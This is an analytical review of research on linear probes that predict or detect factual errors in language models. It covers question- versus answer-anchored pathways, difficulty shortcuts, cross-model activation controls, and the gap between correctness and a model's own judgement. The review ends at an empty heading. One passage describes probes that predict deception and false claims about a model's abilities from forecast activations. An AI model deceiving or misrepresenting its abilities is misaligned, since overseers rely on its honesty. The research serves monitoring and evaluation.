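In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where an answer probe's information comes from. They propose that some of the probe's outputs depend on information flowing from the question to the answer (the question-anchored pathway), while others depend on the answer alone (the answer-anchored pathway). They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions without accompanying passages. They used GPT-4o to identify the key tokens in each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".

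The first step was to estimate how much the probe depended on attention from the answer to those question tokens. For each attention weight A, they calculated a saliency score

S = |A × ∂L/∂A|

where L is the probe's loss. The score is high if a small change in an important attention weight would greatly change the loss. Across the answers to two sets of questions, the scores had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that the probe relied on the question for some answers but not for others.

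Next, they blocked attention to the key question tokens from every later position, in all layers up to the probed layer. If this changed the probe's prediction, they classified the answer as question-anchored. Otherwise, they classified it as answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities shifted substantially in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Blocking random question tokens had little effect on either group.

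They then took correct answers and replaced the subject of each question with one from another question. The probe's classification changed much more often in the question-anchored group. Replacing random tokens changed fewer classifications in both groups, so disturbing the text does not by itself explain the effect.

Finally, Luo and colleagues removed the question and had the model read only its own answer. The probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored answers but stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones. They conclude that the answer-anchored pathway uses evidence in the answer itself.

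Removing the question doesn't remove all of its content, because model answers often repeat part of it. In the paper's example, the answer to the question about South Carolina's capital names Columbia and then says that it houses the South Carolina State House. A probe could judge that text without the question, as a truth probe judges a statement. If the answer were only "Columbia", its correctness would depend entirely on the question.

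Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones were more often about rare subjects. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model checks the answer against the question when it has learned the relevant facts, and otherwise relies on patterns in the text it has generated.

### Testing the rule that assigns the pathways

The rule for sorting the answers has a weakness. It asks whether a verdict crosses the probe's threshold, not how far the score moves. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and blocking attention lowers the probe's estimated probability that each of these answers is correct:

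| Original probability | After blocking | Change | Assigned pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 | Answer-anchored |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 | Question-anchored |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | Answer-anchored |

Only the answer least affected by the question is classified as question-anchored. Answers near the threshold will tend to end up in that group regardless of what the probe depends on.

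This weakness affects the later tests too. The verdict on an answer near the threshold is more likely to change after any disturbance, including a replaced subject. The answer's probability also moves more for the same change in log-odds. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 0.50 down to 0.27, but a probability of 0.98 only to 0.95. The answer-only test could therefore show a large difference in probability between the groups even if removing the question shifted the log-odds equally in both.

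Saliency has a related problem, although Luo and colleagues calculated it before sorting the answers. The derivative of their loss with respect to the probe's log-odds is p − z, where p is the estimated probability of a hallucination and z is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. This factor multiplies every saliency score. It is nearly zero when the probe is confidently right, so saliency is low even if the probe relied heavily on the question. These easy cases may make up part of the peak near zero.

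The link with familiar subjects could also come from the sorting rule. If blocking the question usually lowers the probe's estimate that an answer is correct, the probe's verdict will change mainly for answers it first judged correct. Most of those answers will actually be correct, and many will be about popular subjects. The question-anchored group would then be more accurate even if every answer depended equally on the question.

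Luo and colleagues trained another probe to predict an answer's pathway from its original activation, and it reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 for three models. They interpret this as the model's awareness of which mechanism it is using. But the original activation also determines how close the first probe's score is to the threshold, and that distance helps predict whether the verdict will change.

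A better test would measure the change in log-odds for every answer and check whether the changes fall into two clusters. It could also compare answers that had the same original score. The threshold alone would hardly explain why probabilities in the answer-anchored group barely moved, unless most of those scores were already extreme or increases and decreases cancelled out. There may well be real differences in how much probes use the question, but the evidence for two separate mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that the subject of the question matters.

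Even a truly question-anchored verdict may not come from comparing the question with the answer. Blocking attention to the subject also keeps information about how familiar the subject is from reaching the answer, and that information was available before the model wrote anything. Blocking attention for both right and wrong answers to the same question would help distinguish the effect of comparison from that of familiarity.

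The proposed pathways helped detect errors. One method trains a separate probe for each group and combines them according to the predicted pathway. When the model processes the text again for the detector, a second method uses the predicted pathway to adjust how strongly the answer attends to the question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four datasets. The "two ordinary probes" column is a control that combines two probes that had no specialised training.

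| Model | One ordinary probe | Two ordinary probes | Specialised probes | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.864 |

The specialised probes beat the control by about 0.02 to 0.03, so the groups differ in some way that helps detection. Choosing between the specialised probes at random did much worse than using one ordinary probe. These results support the division as a practical tool, but the division could work because it separates borderline cases from clear ones. Adjusting attention gave larger gains, but it also added trainable parameters in every layer up to the one probed. No published comparison adjusts attention without the predicted pathway, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from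 the pathways.

### Forecasting the answer's activations

If answer activations are more informative, it might help to predict them from the prompt and apply a probe to the prediction. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained models to do this for Qwen3.5-9B. They collected four sampled answers to each of 500,000 prompts from real conversations, averaged the layer-18 activations over the tokens of each answer, and predicted the average of the four results. They measured accuracy by

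R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared variation between prompts)

A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the overall average. A linear model that used only the last prompt token reached 0.784, and a neural network that used activations from the whole prompt reached 0.881. A version of the network that used the prompt's activations averaged into 32 segments scored 0.874 on similar prompts, and 0.731 and 0.684 on two datasets outside its training data.

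These high scores don't show that the forecasts contain information about correctness. Prompts about cookery and prompts about tax law lead to very different answer activations, and a forecast can explain most of the variation by capturing topic, language and format. The difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" may account for a tiny part of the variation, and the best network left about 12 percent unexplained.

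He and Jiralerspong tested whether the forecasts could predict behaviour, not factual correctness. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, labelled answers for problems such as deception, false claims about the model's abilities and responses involving self-harm. The researchers trained probes on activations from real answers and applied them to the forecast activations. For all four groups of behaviour, probes applied to the neural network's forecasts predicted the labels better than classifiers that went directly from the prompt's activations to the behaviour, although some of the gains were small. A forecast adds no information that was not in the prompt, but the network may have learned from its 500,000 training prompts which parts of that information matter for the answer.

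They also trained models to forecast how much the answers to a prompt would vary. Such a forecast could help estimate how often a behaviour will occur across many samples, but it cannot show which samples will contain the behaviour. In the behaviour tests, every method that used only the prompt gave the same probability to all four answers, so the sampling limit still applied.

A model's answer activations could be predicted nearly as well from another model's prompt activations as from its own. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B predicted Qwen3.5-9B's answer activations with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 for Qwen3.5-9B's own prompt activations. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. Most of the information these predictions capture is therefore also present in other models' activations on the same prompt.

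## Testing whether predictive probes read only the question's difficulty

A predictive probe can score well without detecting anything about what a model knows. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of science questions correctly but only 20 percent of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognises only the subject gives every science question the same high score and every history question the same low one. Science accounts for 80 percent of the correct answers and history for 80 percent of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half,

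AUROC = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.80

Many of the predictive probes described so far had about that score, but this classifier does no better than chance within either subject.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of a model that is weak in history but can answer many questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A person who was weak in history but knew a lot about Lincoln would notice that they knew about him, but a classifier that has only learned to expect wrong answers on history would predict failure on every question about Lincoln.

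Besides the subject, a probe can use the type of question as a shortcut. In Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B answered 73 percent of true-or-false questions correctly but 40 percent of those that asked for a number. Faulty answer keys create another shortcut. ParaRel, a set of simple facts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have incomplete answer keys, a probe can score well by predicting failure on all of them, even where the model's answer is right.

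### What a small text encoder can predict

Seo and colleagues estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts without having to identify each one. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer the questions and graded the answers. They then converted each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a small neural network to predict from this vector whether Llama's answer was correct. They call the network's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Finally, they trained the same kind of network on Llama's activations and subtracted:

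model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from Llama's activations − AQE

The AQE was 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.667 on Mintaka, and between 0.68 and 0.70 on four other datasets. A tiny encoder with no access to Llama's activations could therefore predict much of Llama's success.

Seo and colleagues also removed some of the shortcuts. They trained on questions from 15 of ParaRel's 31 domains and tested on the other 16. For Mintaka, they dropped true-or-false and numerical questions, trained on subjects such as films and sport, and tested on others such as history and politics. In Explain, a third dataset, the model has to describe a person, place or work, and any factual error counts as a failure. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

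| Dataset | Llama's activations | sBERT (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, restricted types, separate subjects | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

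The probe's score on ParaRel fell from 0.888 to 0.703, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the loss of shortcuts. That is probably part of the reason, since sBERT's score fell even further. But with the domains separated, the score also depends on how well the probe transfers between them, and Llama could represent a model-specific signal differently for people's professions than for the locations of cities.

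Seo and colleagues also found that a much simpler predictor transferred better to new domains than the probe did. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this average scored 0.692 when the domains were the same, far below the probe, and 0.731 when they were separate, slightly above it. They argue that a single number can hold little information about the subject. But it could still reflect how hard a question is, so its better transfer does not show that it measures self-knowledge.

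### Whether the contributions can be subtracted

The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up to the total AUROC. This can't be literally true, because if neither contained any information, each would score 0.5 on its own and the sum would be 1, while the total AUROC would be 0.5. The difference is better understood as how much Llama's activations improve on the text encoder, which depends on how well the encoder already does.

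The normal-distribution formula used earlier for AUROC shows how much this matters. If the two kinds of information are independent and normally distributed within each class, the best combination of them satisfies

z(total)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

where z converts an AUROC into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. For ParaRel with the same domains, this gives z(model) = √(1.214² − 0.939²) ≈ 0.77, so the model-side information alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78. With separate domains, it would have an AUROC of about 0.69. By subtraction, the model's contribution doubles when the domains are separated. By this calculation, it shrinks. The real distributions may not fit these assumptions, but Seo and colleagues' conclusion that probes draw more on model-side information once shortcuts are gone depends on which arithmetic is used. On Explain, even the simple subtraction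 contradicts it.

The method also assumes that sBERT is too small to encode anything relevant to which facts Llama has learned. This may not hold, because both models learned from text that mentions Lincoln far more often than an obscure senator. If sBERT's vectors reflect how famous a person is, they will predict which facts Llama has learned, and the subtraction will remove some of Llama's internal signal of familiarity along with the shortcuts.

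A small encoder can also cause the opposite error. It may miss signs of difficulty that a larger one would detect, such as a question that requires combining two facts, and the subtraction would then count these as self-knowledge. The larger text embeddings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used did better than most of their probes on trivia. But a small baseline can also be good. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, models had to write conclusions from premises, and four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every pre-answer probe on new data.

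Even a classifier that reads only the question learns something specific to Llama, because its training labels are Llama's successes and failures. It can learn, for example, that Llama is weak in history. But it gets no information from inside the model that could show that a particular history question is an exception.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared several models against the same text baselines, which gives a rough idea of how much such signs vary. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's accuracy was 24.9 percentage points above the best text baseline for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 and 5.8 points above it for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The baselines used simple features such as words and length, so they could easily have missed a subject's fame. The Qwen models' activations should reflect fame too, which makes it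 less likely that fame alone explains Llama's lead, although fame might predict Llama's successes better than Qwen's. Llama 3's developers had also trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, which may have strengthened the signal. Most of the lead remained after refusals were left out.

### Using another model's activations as the control

Once a model has begun to reason, researchers can control for difficulty by comparing different attempts at the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) predicted the outcomes of 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 models using only the models' success rate on other attempts at the same problem, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens of reasoning. It scored 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, about chance, between attempts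 at the same problem.

That result does not hold everywhere. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, across 1,164 questions, simple features of the question combined with token confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But when the probe scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it gave the right one the higher score 74 percent of the time. This test had only 73 pairs, and a language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens did about as well.

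This test doesn't work for a predictive probe, which gives every attempt at a question the same score. The alternative is to keep the question fixed and change which model's activations the probe reads. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's activations on the same question. If the target's activations contain private information about its coming answer, probes trained on them should predict better.

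They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and also took activations from an embedding model. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its documents) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of problems modelled on GSM8K). The probes were linear and read the last token of the question at every fifth layer. Most reported scores are averages over those layers.

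On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were slightly better than other models' at predicting Gemma's success, but they also predicted Llama's and Qwen's success very well, so they may just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues point out that this comparison could hide a private signal, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations perfectly predicted Gemma's success but contained nothing specific to Llama, they would still predict Llama's result correctly on about 800 of 1,000 factual questions. Llama's own activations would have to be very informative to do better.

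### Questions on which two models disagree

To remove this advantage, the researchers tested the probes only on questions that one of the two models answered correctly and the other did not. For TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. Anything that makes a question equally hard for both models can't indicate which of them answered it correctly.

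They still trained the probes on the full range of questions. If the training set had included only questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, Gemma's success would always have meant Llama's failure. A probe could then have found Gemma's signal of its own success, reversed it, and predicted Llama's results very well without any information from Llama.

On the disagreements, a model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 percent, but this is a share of the remaining room for improvement:

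share of gap closed = (AUROC from own activations − AUROC from other model) / (1 − AUROC from other model)

For example, if the other model's activations score 0.50, closing 5 percent of the gap to 1.0 raises the score to 0.525. In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a source, the three original models' own activations had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The published differences and percentages together imply that these activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57. The advantage grew to 0.030 to 0.081 at each probe's best layer.

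A model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics. The differences were close to zero on MATH, and other models' activations often did better on GSM1K, although each pair had only 142 to 216 disagreements. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave similar results on both kinds of task.

On factual questions, a model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers, but they had a reliable one from about layer 10 to 15, and it grew after that. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because each model retrieves facts from its own memory. In mathematics, no layer gave a consistent advantage. This fits their suggestion that success there depends mainly on the problem's structure, which another model can also detect by reading the problem.

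A weakness in the test could give the probe that uses Llama's activations an advantage on factual questions, even if those activations contained only general information about difficulty and no private knowledge. During training, Gemma's signal of its own success helps predict Llama's, because the two models usually agree. When they disagree, the same signal predicts the wrong outcome. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions would hurt both probes equally, but this reversal would hurt only the probe that uses Gemma's activations. The layer pattern does not rule out this explanation either, since Gemma's signal would presumably also grow stronger with depth.

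An embedding model does not answer questions, so its activations contain no information about whether its own answers will be correct. On the full factual test sets, the target models' own activations predicted correctness slightly better than the embedding model's did. This supports the view that the target models' activations contain private information, although the gap may also arise because the embedding model represents some facts less well.

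Another of their experiments tested how much a predictive probe can learn from names and topics. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed them after the words "This text discusses", and trained probes on the target model's activations over this text. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54 to 75 percent of the original probes' lead over chance. On MATH they kept 76 percent, perhaps because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic. On GSM1K they scored about 0.49, since nouns such as "savings account" give little indication of how hard a calculation is. The probes could be using how famous the names are in general or how familiar the model is with them, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

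### Predictors that learn from many models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also compared predictions of a model's own success with predictions of another's, but they fine-tuned whole language models to make them. In the version that matters here, the predictor saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer it. The questions came from MMLU. These are the AUROCs for three pairs of models, in which each model predicted both its own success and the other's:

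| Model to predict | Predictor is the same model | Predictor is the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They emphasise accuracy, which is weak evidence here. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's results with 78.2 percent accuracy. But Llama answers about 78 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it will succeed would be about as accurate.

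The AUROCs are more informative. Each model appears equally often as a predictor in both columns, so averaging cancels out differences in predictor quality. The average is 0.741 when a model predicts itself and 0.732 when it predicts another. This gap of 0.009 is smaller than the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's two scores for predicting itself, 0.730 and 0.719. The results are therefore compatible with no private information or with a small amount, such as Ashuach and colleagues found for facts. MMLU also mixes factual recall with reasoning problems, which would dilute an advantage limited to facts.

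If most of what predicts success is common to many models, one model's record should help predict another's success. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models and compared it with predictors trained on one model each. With only the question as input, the shared predictor was about 2 percentage points more accurate. When it could also read the full answers, it predicted the success of Phi-3-mini, a model outside its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

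In another version, the predictor received the question and the letter of the chosen option. Removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the predictor's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The name added little because the predictor could use its own knowledge of the subject to evaluate the answer.

### Asking the model follow-up questions

A model's replies might reveal something about its knowledge that another model's activations could not. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a question and then asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could explain its answer. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each and trained a linear classifier on these probabilities. This works for models whose activations are not available. However, most of the probabilities are measured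 after the model answers, so the classifier isn't strictly predictive.

For Llama3-8B, the follow-up method scored 0.948 on Natural Questions and 0.949 on SQuAD, compared with 0.652 and 0.699 for a linear classifier on the model's activations at the last token. Asking the model beforehand whether it would be right scored 0.515 on both datasets. On a set of common-sense questions, the linear classifier did better than the follow-up method, scoring 0.891 compared with 0.833.

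These results do not distinguish self-knowledge from question difficulty, because Sam and colleagues had no baseline that used only the question. Two other findings suggest that the method uses more than the model's opinion of its answer. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text usually lowered the scores, but the probability of "yes" after such text still helped predict correctness. And a classifier trained on the replies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.841 on those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so much of what it learned applied to both models.

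The very high scores may also depend on grading. SQuAD answers had to match the reference exactly, so a correct answer in a full sentence would count as wrong, and the follow-up replies might reveal the answer's format. The scores for GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets were only 0.678 and 0.711.

### Why truth probes can avoid this problem

Researchers can test a truth probe on pairs of true and false statements about the same subject, so that recognising the subject does not help. They can do the same for answers by pairing a right and a wrong answer to each question. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used paired examples and reached an AUROC of 0.952 with logistic regression. Similarly, the probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026), which judges whether responses are faithful to a passage, ignores the activations over the passage and the question because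 faithful and unfaithful responses share those tokens. However, balanced labels do not remove shortcuts such as plausibility or style.

The labels of a predictive probe come from the model's behaviour, so a researcher can't write the missing cases and can only discard questions. Suppose the model from the start of this section answers 100 questions on each subject. Keeping 20 right and 20 wrong answers per subject would stop the subject from predicting success, but it would discard 60 percent of the data. Questions about Lincoln would probably still be more common among the right answers than questions about forgotten senators. The researcher could then balance the questions by fame, then by type, and so on, but with greedy decoding each question has only one label, so a group of one question can't be balanced. The disagreement subsets come closest to solving this, because every question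 in them has one success and one failure, from different models.

Balancing also changes what the test measures. A forecast can soundly rely on the fact that a model is weak in history. A balanced test excludes this weakness as a basis for prediction and measures whether the activations reveal which history questions the model can answer.

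## Cases where the correct answer and the model's own judgement disagree

Ordinary test sets can't show whether an answer probe tracks correctness or the model's own judgement, because the two usually agree. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and then judges each one. It accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. A probe that reproduced these judgements and contained no other information would have an AUROC of

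(1 + 0.9 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.85

This matches many of the answer probes described so far. A probe that tracks the model's judgement can be distinguished from a perfect correctness probe only in the 120 cases where the model rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. In those cases, it would rank every wrong answer above every right one and score 0, while the correctness probe would score 1. The same kind of test is needed for Levinstein and Herrmann's objection that truth probes may track belief.

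### Four types of answer

Lu built such a test with four chat models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each model sampled eight answers per question to mathematical problems and to questions about which actor played a given character in a film. If the eight included both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model about each separately: "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." Lu kept the pair only if both judgements were confident, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

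This gives four types of answer. The numbers are for Llama on film questions.

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A (927) | B (1,853) |
| Answer is wrong | C (293) | D (2,487) |

Llama rejected two-thirds of its right answers about films, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted three-quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics. A direction that tracks correctness should rank right answers the model rejected (B) above wrong answers it accepted (C), and one that tracks self-judgement should rank them in the reverse order.

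Lu's probes read the finished answer, before the model is asked to judge it, so the results don't directly apply to predictive probes.

### Splitting the usual direction in two

In ordinary data, most right answers are type A and most wrong ones are type D, so the usual correct-minus-wrong direction is close to the difference between the averages of those two groups. Lu splits this difference into two parts:

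w_mix = μ_A − μ_D

w_judge = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

w_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The judgement part compares accepted with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness part compares right with wrong answers while holding the judgement fixed. Adding the two parts cancels μ_B and μ_C, leaving w_mix.

Here is an invented example with two-number activations. Each score is the product of the average activation and the direction.

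| Type | Average activation | w_mix = (10, 2) | w_judge = (8, 0) | w_correct = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, accepted | (11, 3) | 116 | 88 | 28 |
| B: right, rejected | (3, 3) | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| C: wrong, accepted | (9, 1) | 92 | 72 | 20 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (1, 1) | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The usual direction ranks C far above B. The correctness part also does this, even though it ranks right answers above wrong ones among both the accepted answers (28 against 20) and the rejected ones (12 against 4). The reason is that it points partly the same way as the judgement part. Since μ_B − μ_C equals w_correct − w_judge, the gap between B and C on the correctness part is

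‖w_correct‖² − w_correct · w_judge = 8 − 16 = −8

The second number in these activations depends only on correctness, so the direction (0, 1) would separate B from C perfectly. The correctness part can therefore fail when the correct answer and the model's own judgement disagree, even if the activations clearly encode correctness.

In real data, the two parts could overlap because a yes or no is a coarse measure of the model's judgement. If the model accepts its right answers with an average probability of 0.95 and its wrong ones with 0.85, comparing right and wrong answers within the accepted group still partly measures a difference in confidence.

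### Transfer between mathematics and films

Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on conflict cases from the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the layers between 40 and 80 percent of the way through each model. The last column is for an ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers, fitted without judgement labels.

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Judgement part, accepted above rejected | Correctness part, right above wrong | Ordinary direction, right above wrong |
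|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics, films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics, films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
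| OLMo-3-7B | Films, mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

The judgement part transferred in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness part scored below chance in all eight, from 0.167 to 0.441, and the 95 percent interval excluded 0.5 in seven of them.

In a conflict set, every accepted answer is wrong and every rejected answer is right, so an AUROC of 0.300 for ranking right answers first is also an AUROC of 0.700 for ranking accepted answers first. Measured by how well it ranked accepted answers first, the correctness part followed the model's judgement nearly as well as the judgement part did in most tests, and slightly better in Qwen2.5-14B, so both parts were mostly measuring that judgement.

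The correctness part can score below chance on conflicts without rating wrong answers higher in general. Lu also fitted a regression to all four types, comparing only answers to the same question. The transferred correctness part had a coefficient of 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for judgement. As in the invented example, it rated right answers higher when the judgement was the same, but judgement outweighed correctness when the two disagreed.

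Even on held-out questions from the same subject, the correctness part scored below chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was Llama's mathematics answers, on which it scored 0.693. Llama's activations seem to have contained information about mathematical correctness that contradicted its own judgement. But the correctness part that Lu fitted on Llama's mathematics answers scored only 0.222 on films.

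Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The pattern remained when Lu fitted the directions to the difference between the two answers to each question, so differences between questions do not explain it. It also remained after Lu corrected for the length and probability of the answers. Random directions and shuffled labels produced no such pattern on average. The directions behaved the same way on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted each answer option as if the model had chosen it. Results were similar when Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, whichever letter stood for "Yes", so the signal is not just a tendency to say yes. With the letters, however, two of the MMLU conflict sets had only 13 and 4 right answers that the model rejected, too few for a reliable estimate.

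### What the selected sample leaves out

The main limit is how Lu selected the answers. Each pair needed a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so Lu excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. OLMo gave both a right and a wrong answer to 1,584 mathematics problems, but only 362 pairs met the confidence rule. The sample therefore can't show how often judgement and correctness disagree in ordinary use, or how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from judgement.

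Keeping only confident judgements also favours the judgement part, since it removes the cases where that signal is weakest. When Lu included unsure judgements, the judgement part's AUROC still exceeded the correctness part's in 228 of 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer direction, compared with 252 when Lu applied the confidence rule to individual answers.

Grading errors are another concern because they make up a larger share of the conflicts than of all answers. In the opening example, wrongly grading 2 percent of the answers would turn about 18 of the 880 agreements into apparent conflicts. About 13 percent of the conflict set would then be grading errors, and on those cases a good correctness probe would appear to follow the model's judgement. Lu removed film questions that listed more than one actor, and the results hardly changed. Numerical answers are easy to grade, so grading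 errors are unlikely to explain the results in mathematics.

All four models are small, and Lu tested differences of averages. A probe trained to separate B from C, which Lu did not test, might find the equivalent of (0, 1) in the example.

### Judging an answer and standing by it

Lu acknowledges that a model's "Yes" to an answer may reflect commitment to it rather than an estimate that it is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares these possibilities by having models state their confidence in each answer and then decide whether to abstain. Stated confidence predicted the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. This held for reasoning models too. The probabilities of the answer tokens predicted the decision and correctness about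 equally well.

Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off, confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however poor an estimate it was. To test this, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer, but a noisy estimate of correctness should not have left a remainder that predicted abstention and not correctness.

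In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, although the model had not yet seen that option. A probe trained on correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Adding to the activations a direction specific to stated confidence made the model abstain more or less often, depending on the direction's sign.

### A frozen probe in a longer conversation

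A probe trained on correctness doesn't always agree with the model's own assessment. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to 200 trivia questions were right, then applied the frozen probe again after the user sent another message.

In 81 cases, the model's first answer was wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked it to answer again. The probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for questions outside its training data, whereas the score should have stayed low if the probe tracked correctness. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps.

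Scores for wrong answers could have risen because the follow-up message pushed every score upwards. The published averages imply that scores for right answers barely moved when the user asked again, but those scores were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The result was found in Llama-3-8B, but it didn't appear consistently on held-out questions in four other models.

Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to label its own answer true or false and recorded the probability of "true". For answers that stayed wrong, this probability rose by only 0.01. After the user argued for a wrong answer, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, while the frozen probe fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The probe had therefore diverged from the model's explicit judgement, which was the better guide to correctness. Lu's result doesn't show that every correctness probe measures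 the model's self-judgement.

### Errors that resemble successful recall

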